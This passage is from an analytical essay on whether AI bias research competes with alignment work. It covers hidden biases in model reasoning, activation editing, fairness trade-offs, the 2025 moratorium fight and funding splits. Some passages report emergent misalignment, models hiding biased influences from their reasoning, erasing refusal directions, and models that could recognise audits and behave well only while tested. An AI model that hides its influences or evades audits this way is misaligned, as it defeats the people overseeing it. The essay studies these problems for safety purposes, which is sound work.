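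Newer models do somewhat better on questions about stereotypes. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) tested three models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families on Turpin's questions. For 100 questions, they changed one fact at a time and compared its effect on the answer with how often the explanation gave it as a reason. The correlation was between 0.62 and 0.78, where 1 would mean the explanations matched the influences perfectly. On ordinary factual questions with a planted hint, the two models tested disclosed the hint in only 23% and 12% of cases where it had changed their answer. All these models are fairly small, so the leading commercial models may differ.

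In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for undisclosed influences on seven models' decisions about job applications, loans and university places. They made pairs of applications that differed in one respect and counted how often the decision changed. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a loan application and approved a copy that differed only in a sentence about religion. In its reasoning, the model treated the same debts as a serious obstacle in one case and as acceptable in the other, and did not cite religion in either.

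In hiring, five of the seven models showed an undisclosed effect of race, and five showed an undisclosed effect of gender. These effects were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points, and all of them favoured women and minority applicants.

Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed far more than the other models. Its reasoning mentioned one race-related cue in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and sometimes inferred an applicant's race from a name. Disclosure makes bias easier to detect, but it doesn't help the applicant if race still affects the model's decision.

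### Editing race out of a model's calculations

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) compared the two approaches directly. They gave models real résumés and had them decide whom to interview, changing only the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. They tested four instructions not to discriminate. In a simple test like those in earlier research, the instructions worked, and the open models' racial gap was below about 2 percentage points.

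The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points. Asking commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the employer wanted only the top 10% of candidates. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and it never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning.

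When these biases appeared, they favoured Black and female applicants, even after the researchers deleted every reference to diversity from the company's description. Hofmann and colleagues had found racial bias in the opposite direction when dialect, rather than a name, signalled race. Perhaps developers have overcorrected for obvious signs of race, such as names, but not corrected for subtler ones, though neither study tested this. Whatever the explanation, the developers did not intend these biases, and a white applicant who loses an interview because of a name has also been harmed by algorithmic bias.

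To fix the problem, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal calculations. As a model reads text, each of its layers turns every word or fragment into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a concept such as race often corresponds roughly to one direction in that space. The edit has four steps, which the researchers carried out separately for each layer and for race and gender:

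1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about Black and white people, and calculate the average activation for each group, r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, then scale the whole list to length 1. This gives the race direction, u.
3. Find where each group's average falls along u, and take the midpoint: b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u).
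4. Whenever the model processes a new text, move each activation v to the midpoint along u and leave it unchanged in every other direction: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

If the two averages fall at 2 and 6 along the race direction, the midpoint is 4. An applicant at 1.5 and another at 5 both move to 4, so the later layers can no longer use that direction to tell them apart.

The edit reduced the gap to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was an alumni group at historically Black Howard University or Morehouse College rather than at Georgetown or Emory. The researchers had built the edit from invented scenarios that contained no résumés, so it worked in unforeseen cases, where the written instructions had failed. The edit also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by 0.1 to 0.5 points for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the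 other two.

This is the clearest case of a repair, but it is limited. Karvonen and Marks tried the edit only on open models, since outsiders can't change a commercial model's activations, and they considered only two races and two genders. Other irrelevant traits, such as an applicant's age, may still affect an edited model's decision.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applied a related method to dialect. When given text in African American English, the six open-weight models it tested tended to continue in standard English. Adding a "dialect direction" to the activations in four layers produced about twice the improvement of the best of the alternatives, which included further training.

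The Karvonen and Marks study is also a counterexample to the idea that work on bias takes resources from alignment. Marks works at Anthropic, and Karvonen had a grant from the alignment funder Open Philanthropy. Their method came from interpretability research on controlling models in general. They applied this general safety work to a specific harm and learned that reading a model's reasoning, a popular form of supervision, had missed every biased decision.

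### Can one narrow fault spread?

Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a model on one specific fault can cause more general ones. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't warn the user. The model then gave dangerous advice, said that AI should enslave humans, or otherwise behaved badly in about 20% of its answers to a set of open-ended questions on unrelated subjects. The same code had no such effect when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

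Later experiments produced the effect with other narrow faults. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The damaged models can still refuse plainly harmful requests, so an ordinary safety test might miss the change. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage is broad but uneven. They also found that narrow training changed a model's activations in similar ways on questions about the training subject and on unrelated questions, which suggests that it alters something the model uses for both.

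If racial bias spreads in this way, training a model on discriminatory decisions may make it unsafe in other respects, and work on bias would matter directly to alignment. But the models in these experiments were trained on bad code and bad advice, not discriminatory decisions. The security-class result suggests that the damage depends on whether the examples imply ill intent, and a single biased hiring decision seldom looks malicious. The experiments also don't show that removing bias would make a model better behaved in general.

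*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* found that editing a model internally, by pushing its activations in a chosen direction, can itself cause broad misconduct. Karvonen and Marks moved activations to a neutral midpoint instead, which may be safer, but their tests covered hiring decisions and general knowledge, not misconduct.

### When two kinds of fairness conflict

In the cases so far, everyone could agree on what the model should have done. A résumé, for example, should get the same decision whatever name is at the top. Other disputes about bias continue even when everyone fully understands the system.

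ProPublica's complaint about the software that scored defendants was one of these. The reporters objected that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to have received a high score. Northpointe replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both could be right. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used a simple identity to explain why:

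false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the system flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. The base rate (p) is the share of the group who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

The identity follows from counting. The system correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group that is falsely flagged. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share who will not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

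In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 25%. The system is equally reliable for both, with a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 13% |

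Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the system misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who would not reoffend are three times as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group.

Equalizing false positive rates requires giving up either equal PPV or equal miss rates. The system could flag far fewer people in group A, but to reach a false positive rate of 13% at the same PPV, it would have to miss 80% of that group's reoffenders instead of 40%. If it kept missing 40%, a flag would have to be right 82% of the time in group A and 60% in group B. A judge would then have to treat the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group.

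A more accurate system would do less harm, but the conflict would remain. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates would be 10% and 3.3%, much lower for both groups, but one would still be three times the other. Only perfect prediction or equal base rates would remove the conflict. Better data might narrow the gap in base rates, since courts record arrests rather than crimes, and police may arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour. If real differences remain, somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters most, or whether to use such scores at all.

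Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who generally want to treat bias as part of AI safety, concede something similar. Safety researchers tend to assume that people agree on what counts as harm and can measure it. Some work on fairness is mainly meant to dispute that assumption, or to seek justice for people a system has already harmed, rather than to prevent harm.

A model can also be racist and still be aligned with its user's goals. For example, a landlord who wants to keep out Black tenants could use a model that does so reliably.

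Value conflicts also arise in alignment, where researchers have to ask whose goals a system should pursue when its developer, its user and the public want different things. The important distinction is therefore between choosing a goal and making a system pursue it, and research on both bias and alignment includes work of each kind. Nearly all the technical research that alignment researchers fear losing is about making systems pursue a goal.

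### Why an unbiased system could still deceive people

A company that removed all racial bias from a model would still know very little about whether the model would deceive it. An auditor can test for bias by changing a name and comparing the decisions. This works because a hiring model with a crude racial bias does not hide it. A system capable of deception might recognise the test and behave well until it is over, so a good result would be weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards. Even without deception, the models in Karvonen and Marks' study looked fair in simple tests but showed bias in realistic ones.

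Internal methods are also harder to apply to deception. Karvonen and Marks could find the race direction because anyone can write thousands of scenarios that differ only in whether a person is Black or white. To find a "deception direction" in the same way, researchers need examples in which they know a model is deceiving someone. They can tell a model to lie, but its activations may look different when it lies without being told to.

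Finding the right direction would not guarantee that people used it well. Other researchers have erased the direction that makes models refuse harmful requests, using a technique closely related to the one that removed racial bias. A method for controlling models can therefore support general safety or undermine it, depending on who uses it.

### Which research on bias helps general safety

Research on bias is most useful for general safety when its methods don't depend on knowing the fault in advance. Arcuschin and colleagues used a system that searches for biases without being given a list of them. A language model read sample applications and suggested what might sway a decision, and the system tested each suggestion. It found biases involving race and gender, and also found that some models favoured formal writing or good English in loan applications. To check the method, the researchers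 gave a model secret instructions to favour or penalise certain features and not to mention this in its reasoning. The system found 34 of the 40 planted biases. An auditor looking for a model's hidden loyalty to a company or a government has much the same task, although a model that recognised the audit would be harder to catch.

Luo and colleagues' method is similarly general. It removes every fact from a question except those the model gave as reasons in its explanation, then asks the question again, so an unmentioned fact can't influence the new answer. This cut the number of hidden influences from 12 to 6 for the larger Qwen model but didn't reduce it for the smaller one, which cited different facts in its explanations each time.

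Blocking a label or equalising scores for one list of traits can spare people harm, but alignment researchers learn little from it. Gathering more text in African American English would probably make models better at understanding its speakers but no more honest. Arguments about which false positive rate a court should accept belong to law and ethics, and alignment researchers have no special skill in settling them. This work may be worth more to the people it protects than another interpretability paper, but it needs a justification other than general safety.

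If an engineer who would otherwise have worked on alignment spends a month blocking offensive labels, general safety work loses that month. It loses much less if the engineer builds a search for hidden influences on a model's behavior, because the same search can be used to look for other problems, even if its first finding is that the model treats Black applicants differently.

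## Which measures serve both concerns, and where do they conflict?

Some laws and research methods might serve both concerns. Since at least 2019, researchers have proposed ways for the two communities to work together on them. The proposals differ mainly in how much the two sides would have to agree on.

### Proposals for working together

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that researchers focused on current issues and those focused on the distant future have good reasons to take each other's work seriously. Those working on current issues could use long-term researchers' forecasting and contingency planning. Long-term researchers should care about current issues because the policies and collaborations that form around them could affect what happens later. For example, if a state sets up an inspectorate for hiring software, legislators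 may later have it inspect more powerful systems, and alignment researchers who ignored the inspectorate will have missed their chance to shape it.

The possibility that policy on hiring software could affect the long run is a good reason for an alignment researcher to read about it, but a much weaker reason to give up a grant for it, since almost any present policy could have some long-run effect.

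Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, want the two sides to cooperate on particular policies. They borrow the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. This suits cases where the underlying dispute looks impossible to resolve and a shared practical problem is urgent. They suggest four candidates, none mainly about racial bias: rules against AI disinformation, norms for publishing research that people could misuse, regulation of military AI, and protection from opaque systems that shape what people see and believe. Both sides might support the disinformation rules, one because disinformation misleads voters now and the other because a society that can't agree on facts would handle an AI emergency badly.

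Stix and Maas cite the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems as evidence that unity helps researchers gain influence. Those scientists largely agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, feuded in public in 2003 and arguably lost influence. These are only a few cases, and the treaty also depended on both superpowers wanting it.

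Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement of this kind has drawbacks. It may break down when circumstances change, or cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. It may also settle on a phrase such as "responsible AI development" that commits nobody to anything. And it only postpones the disagreement about priorities. For example, both sides can support an audit office with twenty inspectors, but somebody then has to decide how many of them will look at hiring tools.

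*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) tries to resolve that disagreement. On the usual account, existential risk is "decisive", meaning that a superintelligent system causes a catastrophe abruptly. On Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" account, smaller harms from many AI systems gradually weaken society until an event triggers an irreversible collapse. In the paper's example, set in 2040, AI propaganda has ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and hackers can get into people's household devices. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, distrustful citizens riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

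If Kasirzadeh is right, someone who cares only about existential risk has a reason to work on some present harms, though Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the cyberattack sets off the collapse, while discriminatory profiling is one part of a wider loss of rights. A reader persuaded by the scenario would probably fund cybersecurity before fair hiring.

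Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, which is a reason to doubt that this scenario is an existential risk. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted it. But that interconnected world also recovered, which weakens the example. Kasirzadeh gives no probability for the scenario and calls for computer simulations to test the idea.

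The two accounts also call for different institutions. Decisive risk calls for central control of advanced AI development, somewhat like nuclear non-proliferation, and accumulative risk calls for many bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings. Kasirzadeh wants both, but a government that can afford only one at first will still have to debate which to build.

### Four measures and two test cases

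It is easier to judge whether the two concerns support the same measure when the measure is specific. For each of four common proposals, the table shows which version would work best for a biased hiring tool and which would work best for a frontier model that deceives its developers.

| Measure | Biased hiring tool | Deceptive frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Test the tool as each employer uses it | Examine the model's internal workings before the company relies on it |
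| Incident reporting | Publish regular figures on whom the tool rejects | Report any single serious event at once, including near misses |
| Developer liability | Compensate applicants without making them prove intent | Require insurance or safety checks before any harm occurs |
| Whistleblower protection | Cover small software vendors and employers | Cover frontier developers and give staff a secure route to officials |

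Audits show the difference most clearly. An auditor could send a hiring tool 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except that one name suggests a Black applicant and the other a white applicant. If the tool rejects only the Black applicant in 40 pairs and only the white applicant in 10, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Suppose a frontier model deceives people in one task out of every 1,000. An auditor who runs about 3,000 realistic tasks has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, the auditor needs about 30,000 tasks. If it recognises all of them, no number of tasks is enough, and the auditor has to examine the model's internals. But an audit at the developer's offices could easily miss bias that appears only when an employer adds its own instructions, as it did in Karvonen and Marks' tests.

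Incident reports work badly for hiring tools because bias shows up only when someone counts thousands of rejections. There is seldom a single incident to report, and even more rarely one that meets a threshold like the one in Anthropic's leaked bill. But annual statistics on rejections would not help officials who need to know today that a model has broken into another company's computers.

Liability has the opposite weakness. Job applicants can in principle sue over a biased hiring tool. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 organisations, wants Congress to write "disparate impact" liability into law, under which a practice that disproportionately harms a group can be illegal even if nobody intended the harm. But making only the developer liable would leave a gap, because an employer can use an acceptable tool in a discriminatory way.

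Liability gives a company too little reason to guard against a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is considering a step that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $5 billion, and a purely selfish company would spend no more than that to remove the danger. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the company would pay no damages, because nobody would be left to sue.

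Whistleblower protection does more for general safety than for fair hiring. Staff at a frontier developer may be the only people who know that an unreleased model has misbehaved. Nobody at the vendor of a biased hiring tool may know about the bias, because the vendor's customers hold the figures that would reveal it. A law that covers only frontier companies, as Connecticut's does, would not protect an engineer at the vendor who did find out.

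One statute could contain a version of each measure for each concern, and one register could list both auditors who specialize in hiring and auditors who specialize in deception. A statute with only one threshold or definition of harm will usually be inadequate for one of the two concerns.

### The Senate's vote of 99 to 1

The largest coalition so far formed in 2025 to block a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Ted Cruz tried to put into the Republican budget bill. According to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Democratic side of the Senate Commerce Committee, a later version would have withheld broadband funding from states unless they stopped enforcing their AI laws. The opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center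 for American Progress. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) adds the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals.

Opponents of the 10-year AI moratorium had different reasons. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, the Teamsters object on behalf of workers, while Encode, an AI safety group, cites deepfake pornography and scams against older people. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator whose position became decisive, worried about children, musicians and other creators, and conservatives.

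On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise, a five-year moratorium that would not apply to laws on child safety or the use of creators' likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that LawAI, a legal research group, then published an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not work as Blackburn intended, and that advocacy groups took it to the Senate's leaders. The conservative activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. Late on Monday she abandoned the deal, and early on Tuesday the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

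The abandoned compromise is more relevant than the final vote to whether concern with specific harms crowds out general safety. It would have protected laws on two specific harms and suspended state laws on frontier models, so it is a documented case of lawmakers nearly trading general safety for something more concrete. But it would also have suspended laws on algorithmic discrimination, so concern about racial bias was not what nearly displaced general safety.

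Concern about specific harms ended up helping general safety. People who were mostly thinking about children, wages and copyright blocked the moratorium, which would have stopped California and New York from enforcing the frontier AI laws they enacted later that year.

The lopsided vote makes the coalition look stronger than it was. Neil Chilson, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, says that Republican leaders arranged a show of unity once they knew they had lost, and that the real contest was very close. Shortly before the vote, a reporter had counted only three likely Republican opponents. Even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium, though PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that he blamed the defeat partly on left-wing groups that wanted to "mandate woke AI". In the Maxwell School's *Zhang weighs in on the AI moratorium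 defeat*, the political scientist Baobao Zhang suggests that the administration may have given up the provision to pass the rest of the bill by Independence Day.

The vote also doesn't show that senators cared about catastrophe. Mowshowitz noticed that hardly anyone mentioned it aloud. Transformer wrote that a moratorium covering only laws on extreme risks would probably have passed. Nobody can check this, but it is plausible for 2025 because Blackburn was willing to accept a deal. The result might well have been different after the break-in at Hugging Face a year later.

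### What happened when the allies had to choose a law

Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group, expected the coalition to find it harder to agree on what it wants than on what it opposes. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," Kak says in the institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*.

One answer was to agree on principles, as in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute announced in March 2026. Its supporters included Bannon, progressives, labour unions and faith groups. It has 34 principles under five themes, including keeping humans in charge and corporate accountability, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Such broad themes can keep a coalition together, but they don't settle what an auditor should test or who should pay,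 which is the problem Stix and Maas warned about.

The coalition split that June over the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that combined federal rules on frontier AI with a three-year override of state laws on AI "development". States could still regulate "deployment", the use of a finished system. Demand Progress, which had led more than 140 groups against the moratorium, now gathered more than 130 to ask Congress to reject the bill. LawAI, whose analysis had helped defeat the moratorium, described it as a comprehensive frontier safety bill and argued for fixing it. The chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

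Civil-rights groups objected to what the draft left out. "Leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable," Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference says in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). In 2025 the allies had all faced a loss, but this time the override came with something that only some of them badly wanted, so they had to settle their priorities.

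Many of them were campaigning together again by autumn. On 16 September, 20 organisations sent senators a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that lobbies for AI regulation. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm and the Future of Life Institute, as well as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Demand Progress's campaigning arm and the child-safety group Common Sense Media. They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress.

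This is close to what Stix and Maas had in mind, and the demands are specific enough to act on. But the letter still focuses on catastrophic and "plausibly existential" risks. It lists extra rules for children's chatbots among the things that deserve attention beyond the minimum, and it doesn't mention discrimination. The Leadership Conference, which had sent House Democrats its own request for mandatory bias testing two months earlier, did not sign it. Both letters oppose preemption, so the groups could still work together against it.

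### Where the remedies conflict

The most serious conflict is over preemption, where a national law overrides state laws, because a gain for one cause can be a direct loss for the other. Someone who fears a catastrophe from a single model may reasonably prefer one strong national law to fifty uneven ones, and may accept preemption to get it. But a Black job applicant in a state with a good law on hiring software could lose that law's protection in exchange for a lower risk that everyone shares.

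If the override covered only "development", a state might be able to punish an employer for using a biased tool but not require the tool's developer to fix it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that the developer is the one who can fix a model, whether it is biased or dangerous, because the developer controls the training data and safety techniques. An override limited to rules on catastrophic risk, as in Anthropic's draft, would do less damage.

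This quarrel also occurs outside AI and bias. Mondaq's *Bipartisan Coalition Of State Attorneys General Opposes House Children’s Online Safety Bill* reports that 44 attorneys general opposed a federal bill meant to protect children online, largely because it would override stronger state protections. They preferred the Senate's version, which left those protections in place.

Openly released model weights cause a different conflict. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Researchers who want to remove racial bias benefit from this, as Karvonen and Marks did, and speakers of a neglected dialect could retrain a model without a company's permission. But nobody can recall weights once they are public, and people can remove a model's safeguards as easily as its biases. The case for openness is strong for a modest model that sorts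 job applications, but every copy of a model that can break into computer systems adds to the danger. A developer can instead keep such a model on its own machines and let approved outsiders study it there, which would satisfy many auditors, provided that the developer doesn't choose all the outsiders.

Negotiating time is also scarce, so bargaining over a bill can displace a cause without anyone arguing against it. A senator who can add only one more clause to a bill may have to choose between bias testing for hiring tools and government-set standards for frontier models, even if both coalitions would welcome both. According to Transformer, Politico reported that Blackburn accepted Cruz's compromise partly because she thought it would help her own child-safety bill.

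Finally, a fix can satisfy critics without removing the fault. If a vendor knows that auditors will swap applicants' names, it can train its tool to ignore names while the tool still responds to dialect. A frontier developer can likewise prepare a model for known tests of deception. Auditors of both systems should therefore keep some of their tests secret. Companies will object that they can't comply with a standard they haven't seen, and applicants may want to know which tests an approved tool has passed. An auditor could meet some of these objections by publishing the standard and old tests while keeping upcoming tests secret.

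### Using jobs and children to win general rules

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigning on specific AI harms can also advance general safety. They say that when few voters care about an issue, lobbyists and officials decide it, which in the United States favours the technology industry. They therefore advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children, the topics that did best in the Seismic message test. The resulting pressure, they argue, would create "policy demand" for structural rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

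Their own focus groups cast some doubt on the part about jobs. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about children look more promising, because all three scored consistently well and people regard child safety as a bipartisan concern.

One objection is that the strategy misleads people. A campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about homework and chatbots is hiding the main reason for the campaign, and voters who find out may stop trusting it. Mowshowitz argues that someone opposing a bad bill can honestly point out everything wrong with it, including problems that matter more to other people, but that someone promoting a good bill should say what it is really for before adding the reasons others have to support it. One reader of his account of the moratorium concluded instead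 that winning a vote takes a giant coalition and perhaps some disingenuous arguments.

Mowshowitz's distinction is sound, but whether it is honest to use someone's story to argue for a rule also depends on whether the rule would help people in that situation. An independent audit of chatbots might have helped a teenager like Adam Raine, so a campaigner can fairly mention him when arguing for one. A rule that covers only catastrophic risks from models above a certain amount of computing power would not have helped him. Using his death to promote that rule would be manipulative, even if the rule is a good one.

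The other objection is that people who worry about children will settle for a law about children and not push for broader rules. The evidence for this is fairly strong. Blackburn was ready to accept a moratorium with an exemption for child safety, and by July 2026 the states had passed many laws on companion chatbots and very few on frontier models. However, Common Sense Media signed a letter that put general rules ahead of new rules for children's chatbots. The strategy probably works better when organised groups argue from the specific harm to the general rule than when campaigners hope that voters will make the connection themselves.

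### Where the next dollar should go

Two causes can both deserve money even if one deserves more. Each dollar should go where it does the most good, and the best place for the next dollar changes as a field receives money, because funders usually take the best opportunities first.

Suppose a foundation has $10 million and believes that the good it does is 2√G + √S, where G is the money for general safety and S the money for specific harms, both in millions. It thinks that a given sum does twice as much good in general safety as in specific harms, but that each additional dollar in either area does less good than the one before.

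| General safety | Specific harms | Total good |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0 | 6.3 |
| $8 million | $2 million | 7.1 |
| $5 million | $5 million | 6.7 |
| $0 | $10 million | 3.2 |

The second row is the best possible split. Another dollar there would do the same amount of good in either field, so moving money in either direction would reduce the total good. Giving everything to the more valuable cause does less good than either mixed split in the table.

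The foundation should also consider what other donors spend. If they had already given $2 million to work on specific harms and nothing to general safety, the foundation should spend $9.6 million on general safety and $400,000 on specific harms. Prunkl and Whittlestone reason similarly about their own time. They say they mostly study the medium- and long-term effects of fairly near-term AI, primarily because other researchers have neglected these effects.

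Nobody has measured these curves for AI, and the 2 in the formula depends on moral judgements as well as facts. A funder who gives priority to people already suffering injustice might put the 2 in front of specific harms. Another might think that alignment has more money than good projects, so the next dollar would do little there however terrible misalignment would be. These funders disagree about how much to fund each cause, and neither has to claim that the other's cause is imaginary or a distraction.

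The rule also gives shared measures an advantage. Suppose the foundation has reached its best split and someone offers it a new auditing method that tests for both racial bias and deception. If the method does 60% as much for each cause as a specialised project of the same price, it does 20% more good overall than either specialised project, and the foundation should pay for it first.
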